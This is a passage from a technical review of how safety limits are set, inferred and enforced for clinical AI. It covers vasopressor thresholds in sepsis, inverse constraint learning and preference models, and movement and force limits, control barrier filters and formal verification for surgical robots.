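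Doctors' own choices varied widely too. Before seeing any AI advice, the 19 doctors whose eye movements the team could track chose fluid doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL an hour, nearly as much as hazard D's cut-off of 240.

### When clinicians disagree

The dose of norepinephrine at which doctors should add vasopressin shows how far reasonable thresholds can differ. One intensive care unit, described in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility*, adds vasopressin when norepinephrine above 0.1 µg/kg/min isn't enough. The hospitals in *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock* received a guideline threshold of 0.25, although their doctors could depart from it. Under the standard treatment in *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)*,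 a trial protocol, the clinical team chooses any threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, as well as the maximum norepinephrine dose.

Averaging these numbers would give a policy a single threshold but hide that some doctors consider it too late and others too early. Taking the strictest answer is not necessarily safer, because delay and underdosing are also hazards. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that there is no standard starting dose of norepinephrine and that starting below 0.1 µg/kg/min may delay the return of adequate blood pressure. The strictest limit also tends to get stricter as a panel grows, because new members can only tighten it.

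It is better to find out why the clinicians disagree. Sometimes they have different patients in mind, and a more precise question removes the problem. Sometimes they predict different outcomes, which research can address. The VASSPR trial, set out in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, compares starting vasopressin at 0.1 and at 0.4 in 13 hospitals, with death within 28 days as its main outcome. (The protocol's abstract prints these doses in milligrams instead of micrograms. A programmer who copied that unit into a filter would set the limit a thousand times too high, which is a good reason to have a clinician check the finished code as well as the list of hazards.)

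Until clinicians agree on a limit, a policy can treat the disputed range differently from the values they all forbid or all allow. Suppose every member of a panel would forbid a one-step rise of 0.5 µg/kg/min, but only half would forbid 0.2. A filter can block the first and require a doctor to confirm the second. The designers should record how the votes split, so that a later team knows how much support each limit had.

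### Where patients' preferences belong

Patients can tell a panel which harms matter to them and how much risk they would accept to avoid death, though not how quickly norepinephrine wears off. In the example with two doctors, the choice between a 5% and a 2% risk is partly patients' to make. The sepsis guideline committee worked with a panel of patients and family members throughout. In defining a conditional recommendation, the committee also recognised that a substantial minority of patients wouldn't want the treatment. Survivors may name harms that a panel of doctors would overlook or rank too low, such as lasting memory problems.

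A patient panel can help set a default but can't consent for an individual. Suppose the hypothetical patient has refused further life support and asked only for comfort. If her mean arterial pressure falls to 50 mm Hg and her doctors respect her wishes, their decision is unsafe under hazard A, and a filter built on it would start a drug she has refused. So the state that the policy and its filter use has to include her wishes, and her doctors have to update it if she changes her mind.

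## Inferring safety limits from clinicians' actions and choices

A nurse who adjusts norepinephrine by hand may know when a change is too fast without being able to state the limit as a number. Some researchers therefore try to infer clinicians' limits from their behaviour. One approach fits a penalty function to recorded treatment, assuming that experts avoid what is unsafe. Another fits a score to the choices people make when they are given options to compare.

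### Recorded treatment as evidence of a limit

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts with a reward and a set of expert records, and searches for a constraint that would explain why the experts passed up high-reward actions. Ordinary constrained optimisation works in reverse, from a known cost to a policy.

Let τ be one patient's whole course of treatment and R(τ) its total reward. I(τ) is 1 if the course satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Fang and colleagues, who applied the method to sepsis, give the likelihood of N recorded courses as

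p(records | constraint) = (1/Z^N) × Π exp[R(τᵢ)] I(τᵢ),

where Z is the sum of exp[R(τ)] over every course the constraint allows. The formula assumes that doctors tend to choose high-reward courses but don't always pick the best one. Forbidding a course that no doctor chose makes Z smaller, so every course they did choose becomes more probable. Forbidding a course that appears in the records makes the likelihood zero.

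Suppose the hypothetical 70 kg patient could receive one of three treatments at hour 4.

| Treatment | Reward | exp(reward) | Chance with no constraint | Chance if the jump is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 0 | 1.00 | 12% | 27% |
| Gradual increase | 1.0 | 2.72 | 33% | 73% |
| Jump to the top dose | 1.5 | 4.48 | 55% | 0% |

If the records of 20 similar patients contain no jumps, forbidding the jump makes those records (8.20 / 3.72)²⁰, or about 7 million, times as probable, so the method would add the constraint.

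Real courses of treatment are too numerous to list. Instead, a neural network gives each step a score ζ(s, a) between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and the cost is 1 − ζ. Training changes the network in the direction

E_experts[∇ log ζ(τ)] − E_policy[∇ log ζ(τ)].

The first term raises the scores of steps in the experts' records, and the second lowers the scores of steps in courses the current policy generates. The two terms cancel when the experts and the policy take a step equally often. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) treats this as a classification problem, in which the cost must separate the states the policy visits from those the expert visits.

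The algorithm then refits the policy to earn as much reward as it can under the new cost, and uses the new policy's courses to update the cost again. It repeats these two steps until the policy no longer earns reward in ways that the experts avoided.

### The Constraint Transformer

Fang and colleagues' version, the Constraint Transformer, learns from MIMIC-III records divided into four-hour steps. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, uses the patient's earlier states and doses when assigning a cost, so the cost can depend on how much the dose has just changed. Another layer gives more weight to the steps that matter most to the total cost.

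The method needs examples of unsafe treatment to contrast with the doctors' records, and nobody can collect those from patients. The team trained a model to imitate the records and predict how patients would respond. They gave it a target reward higher than doctors usually achieved and labelled the ten-step courses it generated as violations. The reward depends on the SOFA score, so a treatment that reversed organ failure faster than doctors managed would also count as a violation. The team trained this model only once, at the start, so the policy being fitted never supplies the contrasting courses, which weakens the alternation that the general method relies on.

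The team compared the resulting policy with physicians, a policy trained on a hand-written cost function, and the unconstrained policy mentioned earlier, which made sudden dose changes.

| | Physicians | Unconstrained policy | Hand-written cost | Inferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min | 2.27% | 7.44% | 0% | 0% |
| Changes above 0.75 µg/kg/min | 2.45% | 21.00% | 0% | 0% |
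| Largest dose (µg/kg/min) | – | – | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Fang and colleagues claim that their method reduces the probability of these unsafe behaviours to zero. They measured this by counting the policy's recommendations for recorded patients, none of whom received the recommended doses. In the last row of the table, the policy's dose also never goes above 0.11. It therefore can't change the dose by 0.75, so the zero doesn't show that it learned to change doses gradually.

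The team says that the policy isn't overly conservative, but it gives typical doses as 0.1 to 0.2 µg/kg/min. The largest dose the policy would allow the 70 kg patient is 7.7 µg/min, barely above the 7 µg/min her doctors started with. If her blood pressure stayed at 50 mm Hg on the largest dose, the policy could not raise the norepinephrine any further.

The paper also reports a root-mean-square difference of 1.13 between the doctors' vasopressor doses and this policy's, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. If this policy's doses never exceed the reported maximum of 0.11, its difference can't be more than 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11). The two results must use different scales or different versions of the policy, or one of them is wrong.

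The hand-written cost penalised more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours or a vasopressor dose above 1 µg/kg/min. The policy trained with it never gave more than 0.0011 µg/kg/min of vasopressor, and Fang and colleagues conclude that such a cost is unsuitable. But the cost doesn't penalise doses up to 1 µg/kg/min, so it doesn't explain why the policy gave almost no vasopressor. The training method is a more likely explanation, and it may also have lowered the doses given by the policy with the inferred cost.

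The evidence that the inferred cost improves treatment is weak too. The team took equal numbers of patients who survived and died, ranked them by how closely the policy's doses matched their doctors', and calculated the percentage of survivors in the closer half. A random ranking would average 50%. The policy with the inferred cost scored 60.0%, against 51.2% for the unconstrained policy in the table, but the same new algorithm without a cost scored 58.9%. On vasopressor doses alone, the policy that gave almost none scored 59.9%. Survivors are usually less ill and need less vasopressor, so this test favours policies that underdose.

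Patients with a higher inferred cost were more likely to die, which Fang and colleagues take as a sign that the cost reflects the quality of decisions. But the cost also rose with SOFA score and lactate, so it may mostly reflect how sick the patients were.

### Dead ends and differing goals

Even with perfect data, the inferred limit may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a driver who avoids trees. A good driver never hits a tree, and also never gets so close at speed that a crash is unavoidable. The records therefore look the same whether the rule is "don't hit trees" or "don't enter the area where you can no longer avoid them". The paper proves that, under ideal conditions, the method recovers this larger area, which in medicine corresponds to dead ends, the patient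 states from which a bad outcome can no longer be avoided.

The size of that area depends on how quickly the driver can turn. Qadri and colleagues confirmed this in simulation with an agile vehicle and a sluggish one, using about 200 demonstrations of each avoiding a round obstacle. The inferred area was larger for the sluggish vehicle. Similarly, an intensive care unit with fewer nurses may be unable to rescue a patient from a blood pressure that another unit could treat. A limit learned where nurses adjust norepinephrine every few minutes could be too loose for a filter on a pump whose dose is updated every four hours.

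The proof assumes that experts never break the constraint and that their records cover every safe state. Sepsis records meet neither condition.

Experts may also share a limit but have different goals. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, group unlabelled demonstrations by goal while looking for constraints common to all of them. They tested the method on a small grid with two simulated experts, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. Using ten routes from each expert, the method correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither expert had visited.

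Over 50 repetitions, the method found on average 96% of the forbidden squares, and 87% of the squares it marked as forbidden actually were. When the team treated everyone as one type of expert, the figures were 94% and 86%. Separating the experts into groups therefore improved the inferred constraints only slightly in this test, although it did recover the two experts' preferences.

Shah and colleagues suggest cancer care as a future use of their method, because patients share limits on toxicity but differ in how they weigh longer life against side effects. The method would first need a major change, because it can forbid only states that no expert ever visited. A single mistake in a hospital's records would therefore mark a dangerous state as allowed. Sudden vasopressor changes, which make up 2.45% of physicians' actions, would certainly be allowed.

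### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to give either a score. The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such choices into numbers. If courses of treatment i and j have scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that someone prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)].

Suppose 90 of 100 clinicians prefer a gradual increase in norepinephrine to a jump. Scores of 1.2 for the gradual increase and −1.0 for the jump fit this, because exp(1.2) / [exp(1.2) + exp(−1.0)] is 0.90. Scores of 101.2 and 99 fit equally well, because the result depends only on the difference between the scores. Comparisons can therefore rank treatments without showing where acceptable treatment ends, and a clinician who picks the better of two dangerous doses hasn't necessarily approved either one.

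The model's scores are also least meaningful when clinicians all agree that an action is dangerous. If all 100 clinicians reject the jump, the best fit makes the difference between the scores infinite. Software usually prevents this by penalising large scores, so the final scores depend on the size of that penalty.

A *discrete-choice survey* breaks each option into features and varies them from question to question. For the 70 kg patient, one question might be:

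| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Time with blood pressure below 65 mm Hg | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Risk of a dangerous rise in pressure | 3% | 1% |

After collecting many such answers, the organisers fit a weight to each feature. If each minute of low pressure counts −0.05 and each percentage point of risk counts −0.4, option A scores −1.7 and option B scores −1.9. From these scores, the same formula predicts that 55% of respondents will choose A. The weights imply that respondents would accept eight more minutes of low pressure to avoid one percentage point of risk. Few of them could have stated this trade-off directly.

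Adding up weights like this assumes that enough speed can make up for any risk. Some respondents may refuse every option with a risk above 5%, and the fitted weights would not show that cut-off. The survey should therefore include extreme options and let respondents answer "neither".

### Ranked operations and hospital stays

A single ranking of several demonstrations provides many pairwise comparisons. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) tried this for electrocautery, which cuts tissue with electrically generated heat. A simulated robot had to move its tool to the points where a piece of tissue was attached. A program generated 30 imperfect attempts for each scene, and ranking 30 attempts gives 435 pairs. The team fitted a reward to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula and then trained a policy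 to maximise it.

The policy succeeded about 80% of the time in each of two simulated tasks and outperformed policies that copied perfect demonstrations. In the task with tissue, 815 comparisons were enough to reach that rate. On a real robot with beef muscle, it succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two, the tool stopped short because the camera's view of real tissue differed too much from the simulated views used in training.

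The team in this study ranked the attempts with its own formula instead of having surgeons rank them. The formula rewarded only closeness to an attachment point, and the robot cut with a scripted side-to-side motion. The experiment shows that a robot can recover a goal from rankings, but it doesn't test whether rankings can teach a robot to avoid burning the wrong tissue, because the formula had no term for that.

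*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sepsis and involves practising clinicians, but only to check the labels. The study used 25,370 intensive-care stays. A language model read discharge summaries and scored each hospital stay from 1 to 5, and the higher-scored stay in each pair counted as preferred. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.910 between the model and the clinicians and 0.917 among the clinicians.

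The fitted reward correlated more strongly with recovery, measured by days free of organ support, than a reward based only on survival did (0.48 compared with 0.38). Its correlation with death was slightly weaker (−0.57 compared with −0.64).

These scores have several weaknesses as a source of safety limits. The clinicians judged written accounts of whole stays, which may omit brief events such as ten minutes of low blood pressure, and nobody asked them about individual doses. The scale also ranks every survival above every death, though some patients would prefer death to survival with severe, permanent complications.

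The choice of pairs is a bigger problem. Karimi and colleagues compared only attempts that began from the same scene, whereas Tan and colleagues compared different patients. Sicker patients get more drugs and worse summaries, so the learned reward can wrongly penalise drugs. Tan and colleagues' reward did penalise higher doses in patients with low SOFA scores, which may be sound or may reflect severity that the recorded measurements don't capture.

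### A surgeon's personal style

Surgeons' habits are a clear example of choices that aren't about safety. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons, mostly by moving the camera. Matching the surgeon's preferences came up as a challenge in 20 of them. The tests used artificial models of the body, simulations or animal tissue, so they can't show how matching those preferences affects patients.

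An earlier cataract study shows how style and safety can interfere with each other. In *Towards a Surgeon-in-the-Loop Ophthalmic Robotic Apprentice using Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Gomaa, Mahdy and colleagues (2023) used imitation learning, without comparisons, to train a simulated robot to make the first incision in the eye. One part of the reward favoured a correct incision and penalised cutting the wrong tissue. The other rewarded matching demonstrations in which an expert cut on a chosen side of the cornea. The two weights added up to 1, so increasing the weight on style reduced the weight on safety.

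| | No imitation | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Incision completed without damage | 99.4% | 83.5% |
| Match with a surgeon who cuts on the left | 28% | 70% |
| Match with a surgeon who cuts on the right | 72% | 84% |

A random cut would land on the left 25% of the time and on the right 75%, so the robot without imitation showed almost no style. It still showed none with the two parts weighted equally.

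Gomaa and colleagues call the loss of successful incisions an expected trade-off. The loss was probably due largely to the weights, because every increase in the weight on imitation reduced the penalty for cutting the wrong tissue, which fell to zero in the last column. A safety filter or a penalty kept at full strength, neither of which the study tested, might have let the surgeon choose the side with less damage.

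### Rare actions and unsafe actions

All the methods that learn from records treat what experts avoid as unsafe, but doctors have many other reasons for not using a treatment. A drug approved after 2012 appears nowhere in MIMIC-III. A hospital may keep an expensive drug for the sickest patients, or run out of a cheap one. Most of the sepsis guideline committee rarely or never use methylene blue, but that alone isn't evidence that the drug is dangerous.

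Some actions are rare because the situation that calls for them is rare. If the records contain few sudden collapses in blood pressure, an inferred safety limit could forbid a jump to the highest dose of norepinephrine in the emergency where it would help.

Common actions can be unsafe too. Doctors' records include the guideline violations that Liang and colleagues counted and many cases of very low blood pressure left untreated. An algorithm that treats the records as expert practice learns that these decisions are acceptable. Fang and colleagues concede that their assumption that experts act optimally may not hold.

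The method infers limits from rewarding actions that experts avoided, so it can also miss dangerous actions that the assumed reward would not encourage. For example, if that reward gives no reason to stop norepinephrine abruptly, the method cannot learn from the absence of abrupt stops in the records that they are dangerous.

### Constraint or preference

The 20 records without a jump are overwhelming evidence for a constraint only under the assumption that the jump's reward is 1.5. If doctors value the jump less and its reward is really −3, the chance of a jump falls to 1.3% per patient, and the chance of seeing none in 20 records is 77%. Forbidding the jump would then make the records only 1.3 times as probable. Even with 1,000 records without a jump, a reward of −8 would fit almost as well as a ban. More data of the same kind therefore can't determine whether the jump is forbidden or just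 has a low reward.

Shah and colleagues face the same problem when they set the threshold for adding a constraint. If the threshold is too low, their method treats a square that the experts merely disliked as forbidden. Qadri and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that, for some kinds of constraint, inferring one from a single task amounts to inferring a reward.

If a policy treats a safety limit as a preference, it can violate the limit when doing so earns enough reward elsewhere, as it can when the limit is a penalty in the reward. The opposite error, treating a preference as a limit, will make the policy withhold a treatment that some patients need.

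Demonstrations by people with different goals help distinguish safety limits from personal preferences. If one person prefers to cross grass and another prefers rock, a grid square that both avoid is less likely to reflect preference alone. But doctors with different goals may all avoid a drug because their hospital doesn't stock it. Records from hospitals with different supplies, prices and staffing would help rule out such explanations. Clinicians can answer other questions directly.

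| Question about an avoided action | Answer that points to a safety limit | Answer that points to another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Could you have done it? | Yes | No, we lacked the drug, the equipment or the training |
| Would you do it if it cost no more money or effort? | No | Yes |
| What would it do to this patient? | A specific serious harm | Nothing worse than the usual treatment |
| Would you stop a colleague from doing it? | Yes | No, I just do it differently |
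| How much benefit would change your mind? | None, or only in a named emergency | A modest improvement |

The last question is the most direct test of whether a limit is strict, because a clinician will set aside a preference, but not a strict limit, if the benefit is large enough. Organisers can ask it as a series of discrete choices, raising the benefit of the avoided action until the clinician accepts the action or has refused every offer.

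These answers again require a panel, but its task is narrower. The algorithm can search thousands of records for actions that doctors seem to avoid, and the panel can then decide which of those actions are dangerous. Until the panel has reviewed an inferred limit, it is safer to use the limit to prompt a doctor to check a dose than to block the dose automatically.

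## Movement and force limits for surgical robots

A surgical robot can do permanent damage before its supervisor can react, because an instrument a few millimetres from an artery can reach it in a fraction of a second. Tissue also stretches under the instruments and moves as the patient breathes, so the safe positions change during the operation.

The best-known learned surgical policy is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its robot completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested. The gallbladders were outside the body (*ex vivo*), and none had appeared in the training data. A high-level policy generates instructions in plain English, and a low-level policy moves the instruments.

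*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, describes how a high-level policy and a low-level policy control the robot together. Every three seconds, the high-level policy takes the five latest camera images and picks one of 17 steps, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also decides whether the robot needs a correction, in which case the low-level policy gets a corrective instruction instead, such as moving one gripper to the right. The low-level policy then generates about two seconds of movement. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

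### Task success and step safety in SRT-H

ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* reports that SRT-H completed every step "without error" but corrected itself about six times per procedure. Both statements can be true only if errors that the robot corrected are not counted. Six per procedure is about 48 corrections over the eight procedures, or roughly one for every three of the 136 steps.

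Videos published with *SRT-H* (2025) show three of these corrections. In one, the grasper misses the gallbladder. In another, the clip applier overshoots its target, and in the third it moves to clip both tubes instead of one. Missing a grasp in open space is probably harmless, but an overshoot could drive a metal tip into the liver. The number of unsafe steps could be lower than the 48 corrections, because many of the errors may have been harmless, or higher, because a correction happens only when the high-level policy detects a problem.

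The success rate doesn't show whether each step was safe. A robot that bruised the liver in every procedure would still have scored eight out of eight, and an organ on a laboratory bench doesn't bleed. Eight successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Measuring step safety would require a separate record of all contacts with the wrong tissue, near misses and uses of excessive force.

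Corrections also come too slowly to prevent some kinds of harm. Instructions are three seconds apart, so a tool moving at 10 mm/s travels 30 mm between them, and scissors close in much less time. According to the news summary, the policy correctly decided whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, or about one wrong decision a minute at 20 decisions a minute. When a correction was needed, it chose the right instruction 70% of the time. The SRT-H team trained the robot to recover by deliberately putting it in bad positions and demonstrating the way out. The team describes the aim as handling "small, non-critical mistakes", and preventing critical ones requires limits that apply to every movement.

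### Kinds of limit

The table lists the main kinds of limit, with invented numbers.

| Limit | Example | What the robot has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No-go zone | Keep the tip at least 10 mm from the centre of this artery | Where the artery is now |
| Workspace limit | Keep the tip inside this cylinder | Where the cylinder lies in the patient |
| Force limit | Never press on tissue with more than 2 newtons | Force at the tip |
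| Stopping condition | Stop if the tip is more than 3 mm off its planned path | Actual position of the tip |
| Handover condition | Hold still and call the surgeon if the camera view is blocked | Quality of the view, and whether the surgeon has taken control |

A position limit doesn't control force, because stiffer tissue pushes back harder at the same depth. A 2-newton force limit lets the instrument tip press 4 mm into soft tissue that resists with 0.5 newtons per millimetre, but only 1 mm into stiffer tissue that resists with 2 newtons per millimetre. A robot without a force sensor at the tip has to estimate the force, for example from how hard its motors are working, and friction where the instrument enters the body can distort that estimate.

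The robot's delay in following commands also affects how much force it applies. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot that removes the appendix of live rabbits, described in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*. They measured a delay of 85 milliseconds before an arm responds to a command, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. By those figures, a tip moving at 10 mm/s travels another 2.9 mm after the command to stop, and at the controller's limit of 50 mm/s it travels 14.5 mm. An emergency brake might stop it sooner. In the stiff tissue above, an extra 2.9 mm adds 5.8 newtons, nearly three times the limit. A force limit therefore needs a speed limit near tissue, because the robot can't stop soon enough once it detects too much force.

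Instruments that cut with electrical energy can burn tissue while barely moving, so they need another kind of limit. In the rabbit operations, the policy's request for current had to pass five checks. The request had to be strong enough and occur twice in a row, the jaws had to be closed, someone had to have armed the system, and the operator's switch had to allow it.

A stopping condition can also use signs that the policy is unreliable. The method in *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) adds small disturbances while the policy generates a movement and compares the resulting paths. If the paths spread apart, the robot carries out only the first part of the movement and then plans again. In tissue-handling tests, the instruments reached the tissue in 100% of attempts with this method, up from 80% without it. Paths that agree can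 still be unsafe, because they may all lead to the same wrong artery.

Handing control to a surgeon takes time, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. Freezing is often best, but a frozen grasper keeps pulling on whatever it holds, and opening its jaws could release a bleeding vessel. So designers have to choose what the robot should do while it waits, for each step of the operation. Control can also pass gradually. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review, describes a robot called STAR that blends the surgeon's commands with its own according to a measure of confidence.

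### Control barrier functions

If a robot moves at full speed until it reaches the edge of a no-go zone, it will enter the zone before it can stop. A *control barrier function* makes the robot slow down as it approaches the zone. *SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses these functions in a safety filter. Like a dose filter, it checks each movement a policy proposes and changes it as little as possible.

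For a spherical zone with centre c and radius r, the function is

b(x) = |x − c|² − r²,

where x is the position of the tip. It is positive outside the zone, zero on the surface and negative inside. The filter allows a movement only if

db/dt ≥ −γb.

The gain γ sets how fast the tip may use up its remaining margin. If the tip is at distance D from the centre and moves straight towards it at speed v, b falls at a rate of 2Dv. The speed limit is therefore

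v ≤ γ(D² − r²) / (2D).

If the forbidden region is a sphere with a radius of 10 mm and the gain is 1 per second, then at 15 mm from the centre b is 225 − 100 = 125 mm², and the tip may approach at no more than 125/30, or 4.2 mm/s. At 11 mm, b is 21 mm² and the limit is 21/22, or 0.95 mm/s. At the surface, the limit is zero. If the robot obeys the limit perfectly, b can shrink by at most 63% in any second, so b can approach zero but never reach it.

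The filter limits only movement towards the centre of the zone. Suppose that at 15 mm the policy outputs a velocity of 10 mm/s towards the centre and 5 mm/s sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the centre to 4.2 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the tip can slide past the zone.

A real robot doesn't move at exactly the commanded velocity, so the SSP filter subtracts the largest expected error from every velocity limit. If the error could reach 1 mm/s, every limit drops by 1 mm/s.

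| Distance from centre | Fastest approach, no error | Fastest approach, error up to 1 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 7.5 mm/s | 6.5 mm/s |
| 15 mm | 4.2 mm/s | 3.2 mm/s |
| 11 mm | 0.95 mm/s | must retreat at 0.05 mm/s |
| 10 mm | 0 | must retreat at 1 mm/s |

The filter now stops the approach at 11.05 mm, so in this example an error of 1 mm/s reduces the usable space by about a millimetre.

A higher gain lets the tip move faster near the zone but leaves less room for delay. With a gain of 10, the limit at 11 mm is 9.5 mm/s when the model has no error. Even if the filter ordered a full stop there, an arm with the delay that Yee and colleagues measured would travel another 2.8 mm and end almost 2 mm inside the zone. Hu and colleagues found that raising the gain from 5 to 25 halved the average safety margin, and they warn that high gains can break the constraint for this reason.

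### Collisions and successes with SSP

Hu and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated tasks: reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze and moving a block between pegs. Each task had either a spherical or a cylindrical no-go zone in the way, giving eight settings, and each method was run 60 times per setting. They tried the filter with three policies: one trained by reinforcement learning with help from demonstrations, one trained by imitation, and a hand-designed controller that follows a set path. The table averages their results over the eight settings.

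| Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Worst setting with filter | Success without collision, no filter | Success without collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Imitation learning | 87% | 7% | 18% | 10% | 41% |
| Path follower | 87% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 68% |

The filter prevented most collisions for all three policies and added less than 4 milliseconds of computing time. For the reinforcement learning policy, it prevented every collision in 480 runs. That policy reached its goal in 77% of runs with the filter, a modest drop from about 85% without it, where the 85% includes runs that had a collision.

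The filter reduced the imitation policy's success rate much more, from about 93% of runs (ignoring collisions) to 41%. When the policy tried to pick up a needle behind a cylinder with the filter on, 5% of runs ended in a collision and 12% in success, so in at least 83% the tool neither hit the zone nor finished. This is probably because the filter corrects one movement at a time and doesn't plan a route. If a policy keeps pushing the tool straight at the zone, the filter holds it just outside indefinitely, and in an operation the surgeon would have to take over.

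On a physical research version of the da Vinci surgical robot, the reinforcement learning policy entered the no-go zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none with it. Ten trials are too few to show that collisions are rare with the filter, but the drop from ten to none leaves little doubt that it works in this setting.

### Conditions behind the SSP guarantee

Hu and colleagues prove that a robot will stay safe under their filter if it starts in a safe position. Yet the filtered path follower collided in 8% and 17% of runs in two of the eight settings, and the filtered imitation policy had collisions in seven of the eight settings. If the proof is correct, its conditions didn't hold in those runs.

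The most doubtful condition concerns model error. A neural network learns from 100 demonstrations per task how the robot responds to commands, and the filter needs an upper bound on that network's mistakes. SSP uses the largest mistake observed in trials, but later runs could exceed it. If all runs are alike, the next run has a 1 in 61 chance of containing a bigger mistake than any of the previous 60.

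The filter pushes the tool off its usual path, which can increase the model's error. When the imitation policy moved a block past a cylinder, the model's largest velocity error was more than eight times as large with the filter as without it. An error bound measured without the filter would have been far too small.

The method includes a second constraint, meant to keep the tool near positions in the demonstrations, where the model should be accurate. The permitted distance is 0.5. If the unit is metres, as it is for the paper's path lengths, this distance is longer than the straight path in the tests (0.35 m) and restricts the tool's movement very little.

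Model error can't explain every collision. In the needle-reaching task with a cylinder, the filtered imitation policy had smaller model errors than the filtered reinforcement learning policy, but it collided in 12% of runs while the reinforcement learning policy had no collisions. The filter may have updated too infrequently, or at times no movement may have satisfied both constraints. The paper also cites positive safety margins as confirmation that the robot stayed within its boundaries, but these margins are averages over runs, and the average was positive even for the policy that collided in 12% of runs.

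The proof also assumes that the zone's position is known. In the tests, Hu and colleagues placed fixed spheres and cylinders at known positions, but a surgical robot has to find an artery in a camera image. Yee and colleagues cite errors of 2.6 to 3.0 mm for the best methods that locate surgical instruments from video alone, and 5.4 to 12.4 mm when something blocks the view. Arteries are probably harder to locate than instruments because they have no fixed shape and often lie under other tissue.

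Suppose the estimated centre of the 10 mm sphere could be off by 3 mm. The filter then has to treat the radius as 13 mm. With a gain of 1 and no velocity error, the tip's speed limit towards the artery at 15 mm from the estimated centre falls from 4.2 to 1.9 mm/s. A tip at 11 mm, which the original filter allowed, may already be touching the artery. If the artery also moves towards the tool at 2 mm/s as the patient breathes, a tip at 15 mm has to back away slightly. Larger margins solve this only where there is space, and surgeons often have to work within a few millimetres of the structures they want to protect. Hu and colleagues plan to detect zones from camera images, which would make the guarantee depend on detection accuracy.

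SSP limits only the position of the instrument's tip. It has no force limit, and the shaft behind the tip could press on an organ without breaking any of SSP's rules.

### Formal verification of learned policies

A filter checks movements during the operation, while *formal verification* proves beforehand what the policy will do for every input in a chosen range.

Most learned policies of this kind score each possible action and take the one with the highest score. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of scores each action could get. Suppose the forbidden action could score anywhere from 2 to 5 and a permitted action anywhere from 4 to 7. These ranges overlap, so the verifier can't yet rule out the forbidden action, and it splits the inputs in two. If the forbidden and permitted actions score 2 to 3 and 4 to 5.5 in one half, and 3 to 5 and 5.5 to 7 in the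 other, the permitted action always scores higher, which proves that the policy never takes the forbidden one. Otherwise, the verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof or finds an input for which the policy takes the forbidden action.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained two policies for a simulated kidney operation in which a robot lifts fat away from a tumour. They trained one with a penalty for touching organs or leaving a safe workspace and the other without it. For each of 11 workspace limits, they then calculated the share of the input range in which a policy could break the limit.

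| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 limits | 3.07% | 27.02% |
| Limit on the side of the spinal column | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Limits with no violations | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Tumour exposure score | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The penalty removed most of the violations with almost no effect on how much of the tumour the robot exposed. The remaining violations averaged 3.07% across the limits, but were worst for the limit that protects the spine. Another policy, trained on only three of the limits, never violated those three but violated a fourth across its entire range, so a designer can't assume that a policy that is safe in one direction will be safe in the others.

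Pore and colleagues describe their violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of breaking a limit. That would follow if the robot were equally likely to be anywhere in the input range, but a robot that spends most of its time in the quarter of that range where violations occur would break the limit much more often. They partly address this with 1,000 simulated runs, in which the policy rarely encountered the inputs that cause violations. They also assume that preoperative scans give the organs' positions, and verifying the policy can't show whether an organ has since moved.

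The same group later used verification to select policies for colonoscopy, in which a camera travels through the large intestine. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, divided the camera image into 16 squares and gave the policy only the average brightness of each. A bright edge usually means the wall is close. Under their four rules, one for each edge of the image, the camera must not steer toward an edge when its squares are bright and the rest are dark.

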